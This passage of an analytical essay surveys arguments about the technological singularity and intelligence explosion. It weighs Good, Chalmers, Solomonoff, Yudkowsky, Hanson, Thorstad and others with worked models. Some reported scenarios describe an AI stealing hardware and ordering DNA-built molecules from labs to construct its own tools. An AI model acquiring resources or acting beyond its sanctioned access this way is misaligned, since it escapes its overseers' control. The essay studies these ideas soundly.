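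Bostrom also thought that we could predict a good deal. He expected a superintelligence to spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, whatever else it did. If several independent agents competed, we could use economics to predict some of their behaviour. His most ambitious suggestion was that we could predict the future from values. He argued that people will create the superintelligence, or perhaps become it, so they should be able to influence its values. It will then have the technology to shape the world to fit those values. On this view, a forecaster mainly needs to work out what the makers will value. Each plausible set of values leads to a particular end state, and Bostrom predicted that history would probably settle into one of a fairly small number of these states.

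Bostrom attached an important condition, that the makers don't commit a serious mistake. He saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose sole purpose was to turn the universe into as many park benches as possible, although he found it hard to imagine why anybody would choose to build one. If makers can build one by accident, knowing their values doesn't tell us what will happen. Even a correct forecast of the superintelligence's values might leave most of the future unknown. In Bostrom's example, we might know that a superintelligence aimed to maximize pleasure and still be unable to work out what physical structures it would build, or to imagine what living in the resulting world would feel like.

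### Vinge's replies

Vinge conceded a good deal and reduced his position to two claims. The first was that we may plausibly create superhuman intelligence within a few years if technical progress continues. The second was that its existence would lead to forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He also explained the metaphor in milder terms than he had in *Wired*, describing a singularity as a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description becomes necessary.

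He said he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's argument about abstraction. His intuition still favoured the strong version, but he had found Hanson's view increasingly plausible over the previous five or ten years. He sketched one way it could be right. Most of what goes on in a human mind is unconscious, and a superhuman mind might be similar, with a self-aware part no deeper than a person and an enormous unconscious apparatus supplying it with extraordinarily good intuitions. We could fairly easily imagine such a creature, even if we could not compete with it.

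Hanson was mostly satisfied. On 7 September he wrote that it was hard to object to "qualitatively less understandable", and that the remaining disagreement was about timing. Most thoughtful people would grant that after a billion more years of progress our descendants may be very hard to imagine, whereas Vinge expected something comparable within a few years of the first superhuman machine. The retreat left a milder claim, which is easy to accept because it is close to what people already believe about the distant future, and which is startling only with a date attached. The discussion later broke down over what Vinge's concept included.

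Vinge kept the word "singularity", though. On the mailing list, Michael Lorrey had argued that the singularity is only the horizon of a given person's vision, and that nobody ever reaches it because it recedes as people become smarter. Vinge replied on 19 September, agreeing that someone who became greater than human would see a horizon. He liked the suggestion of continuing change, but he preferred "singularity" for two reasons. First, "horizon" recalls earlier technological changes, which flexible human minds could absorb, and he expected this one to be more like the difference between a chimpanzee and a human. Second, "horizon" implies that the same person travels up to the line and across it, and he doubted that anyone would remain the same person through so large a change. He compared this to an embryo developing into a child, which we don't normally describe as the embryo moving on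 to better things.

Vinge's two reasons are about the size of the change and its effect on personal identity. They have little to do with forecasting, because a change could be enormous in both respects and still be partly foreseeable.

Vinge later returned to the stronger claim. In an interview with Jayme Lynn Blaschke after he had retired from teaching, he called the world after the singularity "intrinsically unknowable" to people living before it. His slides for the 2005 talk went back to the milder wording, "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before". *The Singularity and Schools* (Danaylov, 2012) reports that by 2012 he was defending the term for its sense of "vast and unknowable change". He seems to have used the strong wording to introduce the idea and the mild wording when pressed.

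### Actions, outcomes and understanding

Much of the dispute is easier to judge if we separate three claims about what lies beyond the horizon: that we can't predict what superhuman minds will do, that we can't predict how things will turn out, and that we couldn't understand their world even if they explained it. Prediction and understanding don't always go together. For example, a chess commentator can often explain a brilliant move that they would never have found, and a dog can predict that its owner will come home in the evening without knowing what a job is.

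The claim about actions still holds, within the limits of the chess argument. None of the objections raised in 1998 applied to it, and Finney's insect example, if anything, supports it, since no insect could list a person's plans for the day.

The claim about outcomes is not true in general, as chess shows. A beginner playing Deep Blue can't predict its moves but can predict that it will win. Yampolskiy notes that the developers of game-playing programs similarly did not know what their systems would do on each turn but knew that the systems would try to win. He quotes Yudkowsky on the "weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes". The outcome can even become easier to predict as a program improves, because a stronger program wins more reliably.

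This is easy in chess because both players have a known goal and fixed rules. Outside the game, we may not know what a superintelligence wants, and we probably don't know all the rules either. Yampolskiy adds that a real system's goal might be something as vague as "make the world better". Some predictions are still possible. A machine that harvests and distributes energy efficiently looks like the work of an intelligent designer whatever the energy is for. Bostrom's forecast of expansion through space relies on the same idea, that energy and matter are useful for almost any purpose. But these forecasts are coarse. We can know that White will win without knowing which pieces will be left on the board, and people who ask about the world after superintelligence generally want to know whether they will survive.

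The claim about understanding, which the goldfish and the flatworm illustrate, remains open. Those comparisons are almost its only support, and Hanson gave a good reason to think they mislead. Yampolskiy quotes a historical argument from work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that people of the tenth century could not have contained people of the twentieth, although both had the same kind of brain. This is good evidence that a better-informed opponent can defeat us by means we would never have thought of. But it is evidence against the claim about understanding, because a child born in the tenth century and brought up in the twentieth would have coped well. Still, Hanson didn't prove that we can understand every idea, and some explanations may be too long to follow in a human lifetime.

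On this account, the novelist does fail, but the failure proves less than Vinge thought. To write a superhuman character, an author has to supply the character's actual thoughts and moves, which, by the chess argument, a human can't predict. Someone deciding whether or how to build such a mind needs to know about outcomes instead. Vinge told Hanson that he liked to speculate about superhumans despite his intuition that they were unknowable, and that doing so would be "a matter of life and death" if the transition turned out to be gradual.

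## Singularity as an intelligence explosion

Vinge's horizon depends on minds far above our own. A machine only slightly cleverer than its designers would not put them in the position of the goldfish. According to the intelligence explosion claim, such a machine would soon lead to a far cleverer one. Good's 1965 argument for this fits into four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
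2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that people would never have to invent anything else after the first ultraintelligent machine, as long as it was "docile enough" to explain how we could control it. Writers usually omit this condition when they quote him, but Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* includes it, in an excerpt on Bookmate.

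The third step follows from the first two, but the fourth needs further argument. The philosopher Chalmers (2010) supplies part of it in *The Singularity*. If people designed the first such machine, and it is better at design than they are, it can design a machine better than itself. By the same reasoning, so can its successor. But even an endless series of better machines need not add up to a large improvement. Chalmers gives the example of a 10% improvement that leads to one of 5%, then one of 2.5%, and so on. Each machine is better than the one before, but the total gain is only about 21%.

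### The more-than-one condition

Yudkowsky's core claim in a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is that intelligence is the source of technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. People with brain-computer interfaces, for example, would probably use their better minds to design better interfaces. His strong claim is that this loop goes "FOOM", his word for a very fast runaway, because each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction.

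Suppose someone makes a single improvement, and each improvement triggers the same average number of new ones in the next round. The total number of improvements, counting the original as round one, is then:

| Average number triggered | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| 1.1 | 15.9 | 1,164 | 137,796 |

Suppose the first round produces one improvement, and each later round produces a fixed multiple of the number in the round before. If the multiple is 0.9, the total approaches ten but never passes it. If it is 1.0, every round adds one more improvement. If it is 1.1, the total eventually grows by about 10% a round, until a limit the calculation leaves out stops it. The three totals are fairly similar after ten rounds, so we might not be able to tell from early experience with self-improving machines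 which case we were in.

The threshold means little without a way to measure whether improvements are "of similar magnitude". If each improvement adds a fixed amount of ability, an average of 1.0 gives steady progress. But if each improvement makes the machine 10% better than it was, the same average multiplies its ability by almost 14,000 in a hundred rounds.

The condition also leaves out how long each round takes. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) illustrates this with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in a pile of uranium and graphite at the University of Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It rose that slowly because the pile depended on the 0.6% of neutrons that fission products release after a delay. If the immediate, or "prompt",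 neutrons alone had brought the average to 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. So a fast explosion needs short rounds as well as an average above one. Yudkowsky thinks an AI could meet both requirements, because it could rewrite its own software, or buy or steal more hardware, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

He also describes what might happen with lower returns. In the "intelligence fizzle", the average is below one. Someone builds a machine as able as von Neumann, but the easy discoveries have already been made, and millions of such machines accomplish only slightly more than one would. In the "intelligence combustion", the average is just above one. AI systems gradually take over the work of a world economy that was already growing, and each system contributes only a tiny part. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, who has predicted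 that the economy would have a doubling time of one month to one year.

### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers restates Good's argument with explicit thresholds. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse. He argues that there will be AI within centuries, AI+ within decades after that, and AI++ within decades after AI+, unless something stops people or machines from using their abilities. His conclusion could therefore be true even if progress were much slower than Yudkowsky expects.

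Chalmers expects human-level AI because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, and people, who can plan, should be able to produce it too. He expects AI+, meaning AI more intelligent than humans, because people can usually improve the method that produced a piece of software, for instance by refining a learning algorithm. Copying a human brain in a computer is an exception, since a more accurate copy would not be more intelligent, but he thinks brain copies would help researchers find a method they could improve.

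The step from AI+ to AI++ depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The thesis only needs to hold for one type of system, over enough generations to reach AI++. If superintelligence requires a hundred times human intelligence and each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, 49 generations are enough.

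The argument assumes that intelligence is a single quantity that we can compare across very different systems. Chalmers points out that even then the result depends on the scale. If the argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one, so he needs a scale that fits our ordinary idea of intelligence. He also offers a version that doesn't need general intelligence, only some ability, such as programming, that helps a system build others with more of the same ability. Other abilities will explode too if they rise with that one, which he thinks is more plausible for science than for happiness.

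Chalmers has little evidence for the thesis. He notes that a relatively small difference in design ability, between Alan Turing and an average person, seems to have made the difference between a computer and "nothing of importance". In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) objects that this is one observation from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that returns stay high through dozens of generations. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to design a computer, and that Turing's machines had no obvious ability to design anything. These are good objections, because the example makes it believable that talent sometimes has outsized effects, but the thesis needs proportionality to hold at every step.

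Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but he thinks an explosion is more likely to fail for lack of motivation. People might decide not to build AI+, or an AI+ might conclude that creating a successor was against its interests.

Chalmers distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which computing speed doubles at ever-shorter intervals, an idea he quotes from Yudkowsky's 1996 article "Staring at the Singularity". A designer that runs faster is not necessarily more intelligent, so either explosion could happen without the other. If both happened, and each new machine were twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, speed and intelligence would both pass every finite level within four years. Chalmers accepts that physical limits make this impossible, but he sees little reason to think that human brains are near those limits.

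### Solomonoff's model

Good compared his machine with a single person, however clever, but developing computers takes a large community. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), Ray Solomonoff, who had worked on the mathematics of inductive inference since the 1950s, distinguished a machine with roughly one person's problem-solving ability from a collection of machines equal to the whole computer science community, which he expected about ten years later. His model begins at that later point.

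Let c be the size of the community, counting people and machines, with c = 1 at the start. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and let R be the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Then

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

In the first equation, the community grows by whatever the budget can buy. In the second, computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff sets A = (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173, so that a community of the original size doubles computing power per dollar every four years and one twice as large doubles it in two.

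The second equation is the same as dx/dt = Acx. Dividing it by the first gives dx/dc = (A/R)c, and integrating from the starting values gives x = 1 + A(c² − 1)/(2R). Putting this back into the first equation leaves

dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2

The community's growth rate now depends on the square of its size, c, so c becomes infinite at a finite time. That time is the integral of dc/[R + A(c² − 1)/2] from c = 1 to infinity. With a = A/2, it equals arctan(√((R − a)/a)) / √(a(R − a)) when R is larger than a. When R is smaller than a, the expression is similar but has a logarithm.

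Solomonoff gives 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01, and Sandberg repeats these figures. The exact answers are 4.52, 11.00 and 21.38 years, so each figure is about a tenth of a year too high, which doesn't affect Solomonoff's argument. He doesn't explain his method, but calculating the growth in small steps would naturally produce errors like these.

The times depend little on the budget because most of the growth comes from falling prices. Spending a hundredth as much makes the wait less than five times as long. The growth also comes very late. At R = 0.1, the community takes 5.3 years to double, 9.8 years to reach ten times its original size and 10.9 years to reach a hundred times. Its size becomes infinite about six weeks later.

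Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to one brain cost $10 million in 1985, so 10,000 of these machines would cost $100 billion. At the existing rate of progress, that total would fall to $100 million in forty years, which puts the starting point in 2025. Spending $10 million a year after that corresponds to R = 0.1. The equations then give an infinite number of researchers in 2036, but Solomonoff wrote that infinities in science usually show that the equations have stopped being valid, and he claimed only that growth would be at least a hundredfold. He thought the weak point was the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, which had so far required a series of radically new technologies.

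In these equations, the number of researchers grows, which Chalmers calls a "population explosion", but no machine has to become smarter than a person. So the loop can run away even if the proportionality thesis is false, as long as more researchers keep making computers cheaper at the rate Solomonoff assumed.

### Whether improvements get harder

Hanson questioned this kind of assumption in the 1998 symposium on Vinge. He asked readers to imagine an engineer whose task is to make itself 1% smarter. He said people who expect an explosion assume the task stays equally hard as the engineer improves. Suppose the first 1% takes a year. If the task never gets harder, each step is slightly quicker than the last and the engineer becomes infinitely smart after 101 years. If the task gets 1% harder at every step, each step still takes a year. If it gets 2% harder, the hundredth step takes more than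 two and a half years.

He thought the task would get harder, because people make the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable ideas early, and the benefit of further schooling eventually falls. Average scores on intelligence tests rose steadily throughout the twentieth century but did not accelerate. His most pointed example was the computer industry. Computers had made engineers much more capable for decades, but design problems had also become harder, and Moore's law had not sped up.

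Yudkowsky replies that farming, science and computers made humanity far more productive, but nobody could reinvest the gains in a larger brain, faster neurons or better basic mental algorithms, whereas an AI could. This difference explains why the past might be a poor guide to an AI's growth, but it doesn't show that the return would be above the threshold. Yudkowsky also appeals to evolution, which did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He calls this comparison "incredibly oversimplified".

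Thorstad answers that ideas run out because of the problem itself, whoever is working on it. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where even a better angler finds that the easy fish have gone. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, he reports, the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of eighteen, and the industry kept Moore's law going only by adding labour and money. An eighteenfold increase in research kept progress at the same rate, whereas in Solomonoff's second equation it would have made progress eighteen times as fast.

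That is strong evidence against the equation as Solomonoff wrote it, but weaker evidence against a runaway. An eighteenfold increase in effort is a little more than four doublings. Over the same 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, following Moore's law, so each doubling of effort produced about five doublings of output. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, also estimate about five, using computing power per dollar. They argue that progress accelerates if output more than doubles whenever the inputs double, because the extra output can then become the input for a faster next round.

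On this reading, Moore's law failed to accelerate because chips did not do the research that improved them. Chips improved about three-million-fold while research effort grew eighteenfold, so each doubling of effort came with about five doublings of chip performance. If chips had done the research, the effort would have grown as they improved. Hanson's observation about engineers is therefore compatible with an intelligence explosion once research is automated. But the figure of five covers all inputs, including equipment, and Davidson and colleagues expect a lower figure for cognitive work alone. Returns could also fall as chips approach physical limits.

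### Waiting for experiments and for other people

In the same 1998 symposium, the philosopher Max More, a leading Extropian, accepted that people would build human-level AI but expected "a Surge, not a Singularity" to follow. He pointed out that cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence and have not used it to make themselves smarter. A machine that thought like a person but much faster, he argued, would still have only a person's imagination. It would have to wait for the results of experiments, and it would need money and the cooperation of slower people and organisations to get anything done. Businesses had used computers for decades before the gains showed up in productivity.

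Thorstad makes a similar point about bottlenecks. If a process spends one-tenth of its time on steps that we can't speed up, it can never become more than ten times faster. Applied to More's example, this means that a research project that spends a tenth of its time waiting for experiments could become at most ten times faster, even if thinking took no time.

That limit holds only if the researcher keeps running the same experiments. Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent agent, unlike a pile of uranium, will look for ways around an obstacle. It might run fewer, more informative experiments, or work on something that doesn't need any. In his own scenario, an AI emails DNA sequences to laboratories, which make molecules from them within 72 hours, and the AI uses the molecules to build its own tools. The AI still has to wait for the molecules, and they have to work. He has shown that some delays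 are shorter than More supposed, but not that every necessary step has a quick substitute.

More conceded that a superintelligence should find it easier than we do to build something smarter still, and that enormous improvements in intelligence might come over years, decades or centuries. If they took decades, Chalmers could count that as a success for his argument. More objected mainly to the speed of the change and the idea of a sudden break.

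### Thorstad's burden of proof

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a meaningful idea and that machines may come close to the human level. He disputes the claim that their intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude above ours. He considers this claim extraordinary and thinks its supporters need correspondingly strong evidence. Besides harder problems and bottlenecks, he cites physical constraints. For example, the best transistors are only about ten times the diameter of an atom, and new chip plants cost billions of dollars.

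He also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the hardware behind it. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He reports that exponential increases in computing power produced roughly linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reservoirs.

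The results for chess and Go depend on the scale, as Chalmers had warned. In the Elo system, which both games use, a lead of 400 points means odds of roughly ten to one, whatever the players' level. A program that gains 400 points every decade therefore improves linearly in rating, but its odds against any fixed opponent grow exponentially, by a factor of ten each decade. Thorstad asks the better question of whether a given gain, on any scale, makes a machine proportionately better at designing AI, which chess ratings don't measure.

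He is right that Chalmers's argument doesn't meet the burden. But he also writes that the falsity of the hypothesis "should be uncontroversial", and his evidence doesn't support that. Falling research productivity shows that returns diminish, but not that they diminish fast enough to stop the loop. The semiconductor figures he relies on suggest that returns in that industry didn't diminish that fast.

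### Three kinds of explosion

Davidson and colleagues, writing for the research organisation Forethought, divide what Good treated as one activity, "the design of machines", into three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms, data and training methods that produce better AI. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips. In the chip production loop, robots mine the materials and build and run the factories that make more chips. The researchers expect AI to automate these activities in that order, because software work is entirely virtual and robotics has advanced relatively slowly.

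They then distinguish three explosions by how many of the loops each one needs. Their rough estimates, from March 2025, leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war. They measure the room for growth using effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for software improvements.

| Explosion | Loops it needs | Slowest step | Chance that progress accelerates | Possible growth before physical limits |
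|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Software | Training new models (months) | about 50% | about 10^12 times |
| AI-technology | Software and chip technology | Making a new stock of chips (many months) | about 75% | about 10^18 times |
| Full-stack | All three | Building chip factories (years) | about 90% | about 10^23 times |

The production loop is the slowest of these explosions and also the most likely to keep accelerating. Twice as many robots can build about twice as many robots and factories, so the loop needs only a little technical progress to pass the threshold. The software loop has to pass it through new ideas alone. Davidson and colleagues estimate that doubling research effort yields 1.2 doublings of software progress, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. That range extends well below and above the threshold of one, so it leaves open whether software could explode by itself.

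People on opposite sides of the debate have often had different loops in mind. Yudkowsky's fast scenario begins with software and whatever hardware the AI can buy or steal. Solomonoff's model holds software fixed and relies on better chips, which it assumes factories can supply in whatever quantity the budget allows. Hanson's evidence about engineers concerns chip technology, while the physical delays More describes affect the production loop most and the software loop least. A sound argument against a software explosion may therefore not apply to a full-stack one.

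Davidson and colleagues also use "intelligence explosion" more loosely than Yudkowsky did. They would apply it even if replacing human researchers with AI made progress much faster but the pace then stopped rising. That case would not meet the more-than-one condition, so someone could accept an intelligence explosion in their sense but not in his.

They describe several ways the loops might combine. In their "bumpy" scenario, software improvements raise effective compute about a thousandfold and then stall, and growth resumes later, slowly at first, as AI takes over chip design and production. In their "gradual" scenario, neither software nor chip design is enough to cause an explosion, and the full-stack explosion starts at about the pace of AI progress between 2020 and 2024. The type of explosion would also affect who controlled it. A software explosion would favour whoever already had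 the most chips and the best algorithms, most likely a company in the United States. A full-stack explosion would need mines, power stations and factories, which would give more influence to countries that can build quickly, such as China and the Gulf states.

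## Catalogues of more than three meanings

Two lists of what people mean by "singularity" predate Yudkowsky's three schools. Each also had three entries, though not the same three as his. Later lists had nine and seventeen entries, and one group of researchers tried to fit every version into a single formula.

### Two earlier lists of three

Sandberg drew up one of these lists in the 1990s. The Australian writer Damien Broderick, who had published a book on the subject in 1997, described it in his comment for Hanson's 1998 symposium. The first meaning was the Transcension, in which people enhance themselves, or copy their minds into computers, and become something completely different and unknowable. The second was the Inflexion Point, where the long S-curve of progress stops getting steeper and begins to level off. The last was the Wall, or Prediction Horizon, the date after which the world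 becomes too strange for us to predict or understand much of it.

Sandberg considered the Transcension the most dangerous of these ideas because it overwhelms people. He complained that many discussions end when somebody says we can't predict anything about the world afterwards, much as a believer might appeal to God's will. The complaint applies at least as well to the Prediction Horizon. Broderick distinguished the two on the grounds that a horizon only reflects our ignorance, whereas a Transcension would be a real change in the world, whether or not anyone predicted it.

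In his comment for the same symposium, Bostrom distinguished Verticality (extremely fast technological development), Superintelligence (the creation of superhuman AI) and Unpredictability. He was unsure which of these belonged to the definition of the singularity, though he thought Vinge believed in all three. If superintelligence arrived and progress became extremely fast, but we could still foresee a good deal, we could say either that there was no singularity or that there was one and Vinge was mistaken about its nature. Bostrom called this "a purely verbal question", but one worth settling so that people did not talk past one another.

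Vinge partly settled this in a reply that Hanson quoted on the mailing list, calling Verticality "just a plausible side effect" of creating superintelligence. Before humans, life could adapt only through natural selection, in which every change is tested in the real world. People can run simulations in their heads, which is far quicker, and machines may run them faster still. So Vinge defined the singularity by the new minds and treated the speed as a consequence.

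In his examples, Bostrom judges whether a change is a singularity by its speed. He expected that if nobody had superintelligence, molecular manufacturing, which would build objects from individual molecules, would bring very fast progress but no singularity, because the design work would spread the change over several years. He thought superintelligence without molecular manufacturing might still bring a singularity, because important features of the world could change in a very short time.

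### Sandberg's nine meanings

By 2010 Sandberg had collected nine meanings from the literature, and he repeated them the following year in *Models of a Singularity (extended abstract)*. Some overlap and some may imply others, and he did not present them as rivals.

- Accelerating change is the meaning that Kurzweil and Smart use, with the falling price of computing as the standard example.
- Self-improving technology means that better tools speed up the development of still better ones, as when engineers use this year's computers to design next year's chips. Sandberg names the computer scientist Gary Flake.
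- The intelligence explosion is Good's and Yudkowsky's meaning. An AI might rewrite its own learning algorithm and use what it gained to rewrite the algorithm again.
- The emergence of superintelligence was the Singularity Institute's definition. A laboratory that built one machine smarter than any person, and never improved it, would satisfy it.
- The prediction horizon is Vinge's meaning, and his example is the novelist who can't write the superhuman character.
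- A phase transition is a shift to a new form of organisation, as when single cells joined to form animals. Sandberg names the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin and the cyberneticists Valentin Turchin and Francis Heylighen.
- A complexity disaster happens when growing interconnection brings larger rewards but also more instability, until there is a crisis. In a network of banks, for example, each new link may raise profits and also help failures to spread. Sandberg names the physicists Didier Sornette and Geoffrey West.
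- The inflexion point is the same idea as in Sandberg's earlier list. Sales of a new product often peak when about half the eventual buyers have bought one. Modis uses this meaning, and so did the Extropians in their list of frequently asked questions.
- Infinite progress means that some measure of progress becomes infinite at a finite date, as computing speed would in the speed explosion that Chalmers describes. Sandberg found few believers, if any. He allows a possible exception for the physicist Frank Tipler, who predicts that a collapsing universe would reach an infinite information state at its end.

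The phase transition, the complexity disaster and the inflexion point have no place among Yudkowsky's three schools.

Turchin calls this kind of phase transition a metasystem transition, in which several separate systems combine under a new level of control. The control is crude at first and mostly coordinates the parts, which then specialise as it becomes more effective. Multicellular bodies and animal societies are biological examples, and some writers expect humanity, or part of it, to become a superorganism in the same way. Heylighen gives a reason to expect this soon. Competition for scarce resources favours doing more with less, so people become better at moving goods and information. They also leave their solutions where others can find and build on them, as ants leave trails, and each improvement in this shared medium speeds up the next.

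This account is almost entirely qualitative, and Sandberg notes that the phase transition is undefined without a detailed model of how the parts behave. That makes it hard to say whether the transition has already happened, unless its supporters specify which new level of organisation counts. Vinge recalled presenting the idea of such a superorganism at an artificial intelligence conference in 1982, where an audience member said that this version had happened centuries ago. Damien Sullivan made a similar argument on the mailing list in 1998. Companies already produce things that no single person fully understands, such as the Boeing 747, so he expected that linking brains directly would transform individual lives but change much less above the level of the individual.

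The complexity disaster has a more definite mechanism. In the model of cities that Sandberg associates with it, a city spends resources on maintaining what it has and on growing. Larger cities get more out of each resident, so growth accelerates towards infinity until resources run short. An innovation can rescue the city, but growth then resumes faster than before and the next crisis arrives sooner. If the first innovation lasts fifty years and each later one lasts four-fifths as long as the one before, the city would need innovations infinitely often after 250 years. On this view, an infinite value in the equations is a sign that the way the system works will change abruptly. The change might be a collapse, and it could happen without anyone having built an intelligent machine.

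We may already have passed the inflexion point. Modis thinks that change is now about as fast as it will ever be, and on LePoire's curve physics had its singularity in 1925. The definition also depends on how one measures speed. On a logistic curve, the amount of new knowledge per year peaks at the halfway point, but the percentage growth rate is highest at the start and has halved by then. Someone who follows doubling times, as Kurzweil does, would have noticed the slowdown long before Modis's singularity.

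Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, applied the same term to the growth of a single AI's intelligence, whereas Modis applied it to civilisation. Gains in intelligence would let the AI make itself more efficient, which would make it more intelligent again. If that reaction died out before the AI was unimaginably far above human intelligence, he called it "an Inflexion Point, not a Singularity Point".

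Sandberg added two distinctions that apply to all nine meanings. A singularity may be local, if one machine or a small group takes off, or global, if the whole economy does. It may also be fast or slow, and he gives four timescales: those of computers, hardware development, human lives and history. A system that improved itself over a weekend would be a local, fast singularity, while a change in the world economy over two centuries would be a global, slow one. In principle this turns nine meanings into 72, most of which nobody holds. People who agree on all this may still disagree about whether what matters is the moment itself, its uniqueness in history or the long trend behind it.

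### One formula for all of them

The computer scientist Amnon Eden tried to find what the accounts had in common. For a conference in Munich, Eden (2010) asked contributors what exactly they were claiming, what was accelerating, and whether a singularity was a sudden break or a long process like one of Alvin Toffler's "waves" of civilisation. Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012) still allow for both in *Singularity Hypotheses*, the overview for a collection of essays that grew out of this work. They describe the singularity as "an event or phase" that will radically change human civilisation before the middle of the century.

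Thorstad takes his definition from them. On his reading, a singularity hypothesis consists of a quantity, a claim that its growth will accelerate, and a claim that the acceleration will lead to a discontinuity in human history. Specifying the quantity does the most to clear up arguments. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, lists what various writers have chosen. Good chose intelligence, Kurzweil chose computations per second per dollar, and Hanson chose economic growth. The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson chose energy rate density, the energy that flows through each gram of a system every second. By this standard, "progress is accelerating" is not yet a hypothesis, because it doesn't specify a quantity. A slowdown in one of these quantities doesn't refute a claim about another unless someone shows that the two move together.

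By 2016 Eden had changed the three elements to acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. He explained in a note that the 2012 version had left out superintelligence because its authors took it to be implied. He now held that "all careful expositions" of a singularity by mid-century share these three characteristics. This claim is hard to test, because Eden can always class an account that lacks one of them as careless or as criticism. Chaisson, for example, accepts acceleration and superintelligence but sees no reason to think the next step is more important on a cosmic scale than earlier increases in complexity. Eden therefore places him among the opponents.

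Superintelligence could also arrive without acceleration or a feedback loop. In what Sandberg calls a linear takeover, machine intelligence rises by the same amount every year, starting from far below ours. People hardly notice differences between machines much less intelligent than they are, so they see little progress and are surprised when the machines pass quickly through the narrow range of human ability.

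Eden's "discontinuity" combines two of the older meanings. He first uses it for a turning point in history, but then explains it with the event horizon. The two differ because people can sometimes see a turning point coming, such as the end of a war. He also traces the metaphor to black holes rather than mathematics, which is right for Vinge but doesn't fit Ulam's "essential singularity".

Finally, Eden divides singularities into those involving artificial superintelligence, which people often fear, and those involving enhanced, posthuman people, which they usually hope for. He blames much of the bad temper in the debate on confusion between the two. But these are routes to a singularity rather than meanings of the word, and Vinge accepted both in his 1993 essay. Either route could turn out well or badly, since enhanced people might be dangerous and a machine might be helpful.

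### Popular lists

The best-known popular list, Danaylov's (2012) *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*, is longer than Sandberg's but less orderly. It quotes writers in rough chronological order. The seventeenth entry is only an invitation for readers to supply their own definition, and seven of the other sixteen don't define the singularity. Good's entry, for instance, is his passage on the intelligence explosion, and Bostrom's is a definition of superintelligence. The oldest entry comes from R. Thornton, the editor of a magazine called the *Primitive Expounder*, who worried in 1847 about a new mechanical calculator. He wondered whether such machines, once perfected, might think of a plan "to remedy all their own defects" and then produce ideas beyond human reach. Good described the same kind of feedback loop more than a century later.

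David Wood's *What is the Singularity?* sorts the meanings by usage instead. Three of his four usages are Kurzweil's, Vinge's, and the displacement of humans by more intelligent machines. The fourth, he says, is that of Singularity University, which teaches courses on fast-growing technologies and uses the word for disruption in a single industry, such as the replacement of film by digital photography. By that standard there have been many singularities. Wood rejects the idea that the singularity is when an AI becomes self-aware, pointing out that a machine could inspect and improve its own code without having any feelings.

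Wood's own definition requires a radical break in history, AI comprehensively more intelligent than people, a change lasting at most about a decade, and outcomes practically impossible to foresee. This raises Bostrom's verbal question again. If the change took fifteen years, or if someone foresaw the outcome, Wood would have to say it wasn't the singularity, however similar it was.

The table shows how the main lists divide the subject. A dash means that the list has no separate entry for an idea.

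| Idea | Sandberg, 1990s | Bostrom, 1998 | Yudkowsky, 2007 | Sandberg, 2010 | Eden, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very fast or accelerating progress | – | Verticality | Accelerating change | Accelerating change; self-improving technology | Acceleration |
| Minds that improve minds | – | – | Intelligence explosion | Intelligence explosion | – |
| Minds far above ours | Transcension | Superintelligence | Result of the explosion | Emergence of superintelligence | Superintelligence |
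| Failure of prediction | Prediction Horizon | Unpredictability | Event horizon | Prediction horizon | Part of discontinuity |
| New form of life or society | Transcension | – | – | Phase transition | Part of discontinuity |
| Crisis caused by complexity | – | – | – | Complexity disaster | – |
| Progress at its fastest | Inflexion Point | – | Rejected | Inflexion point | – |
| Infinite value at a finite date | – | – | – | Infinite progress | – |

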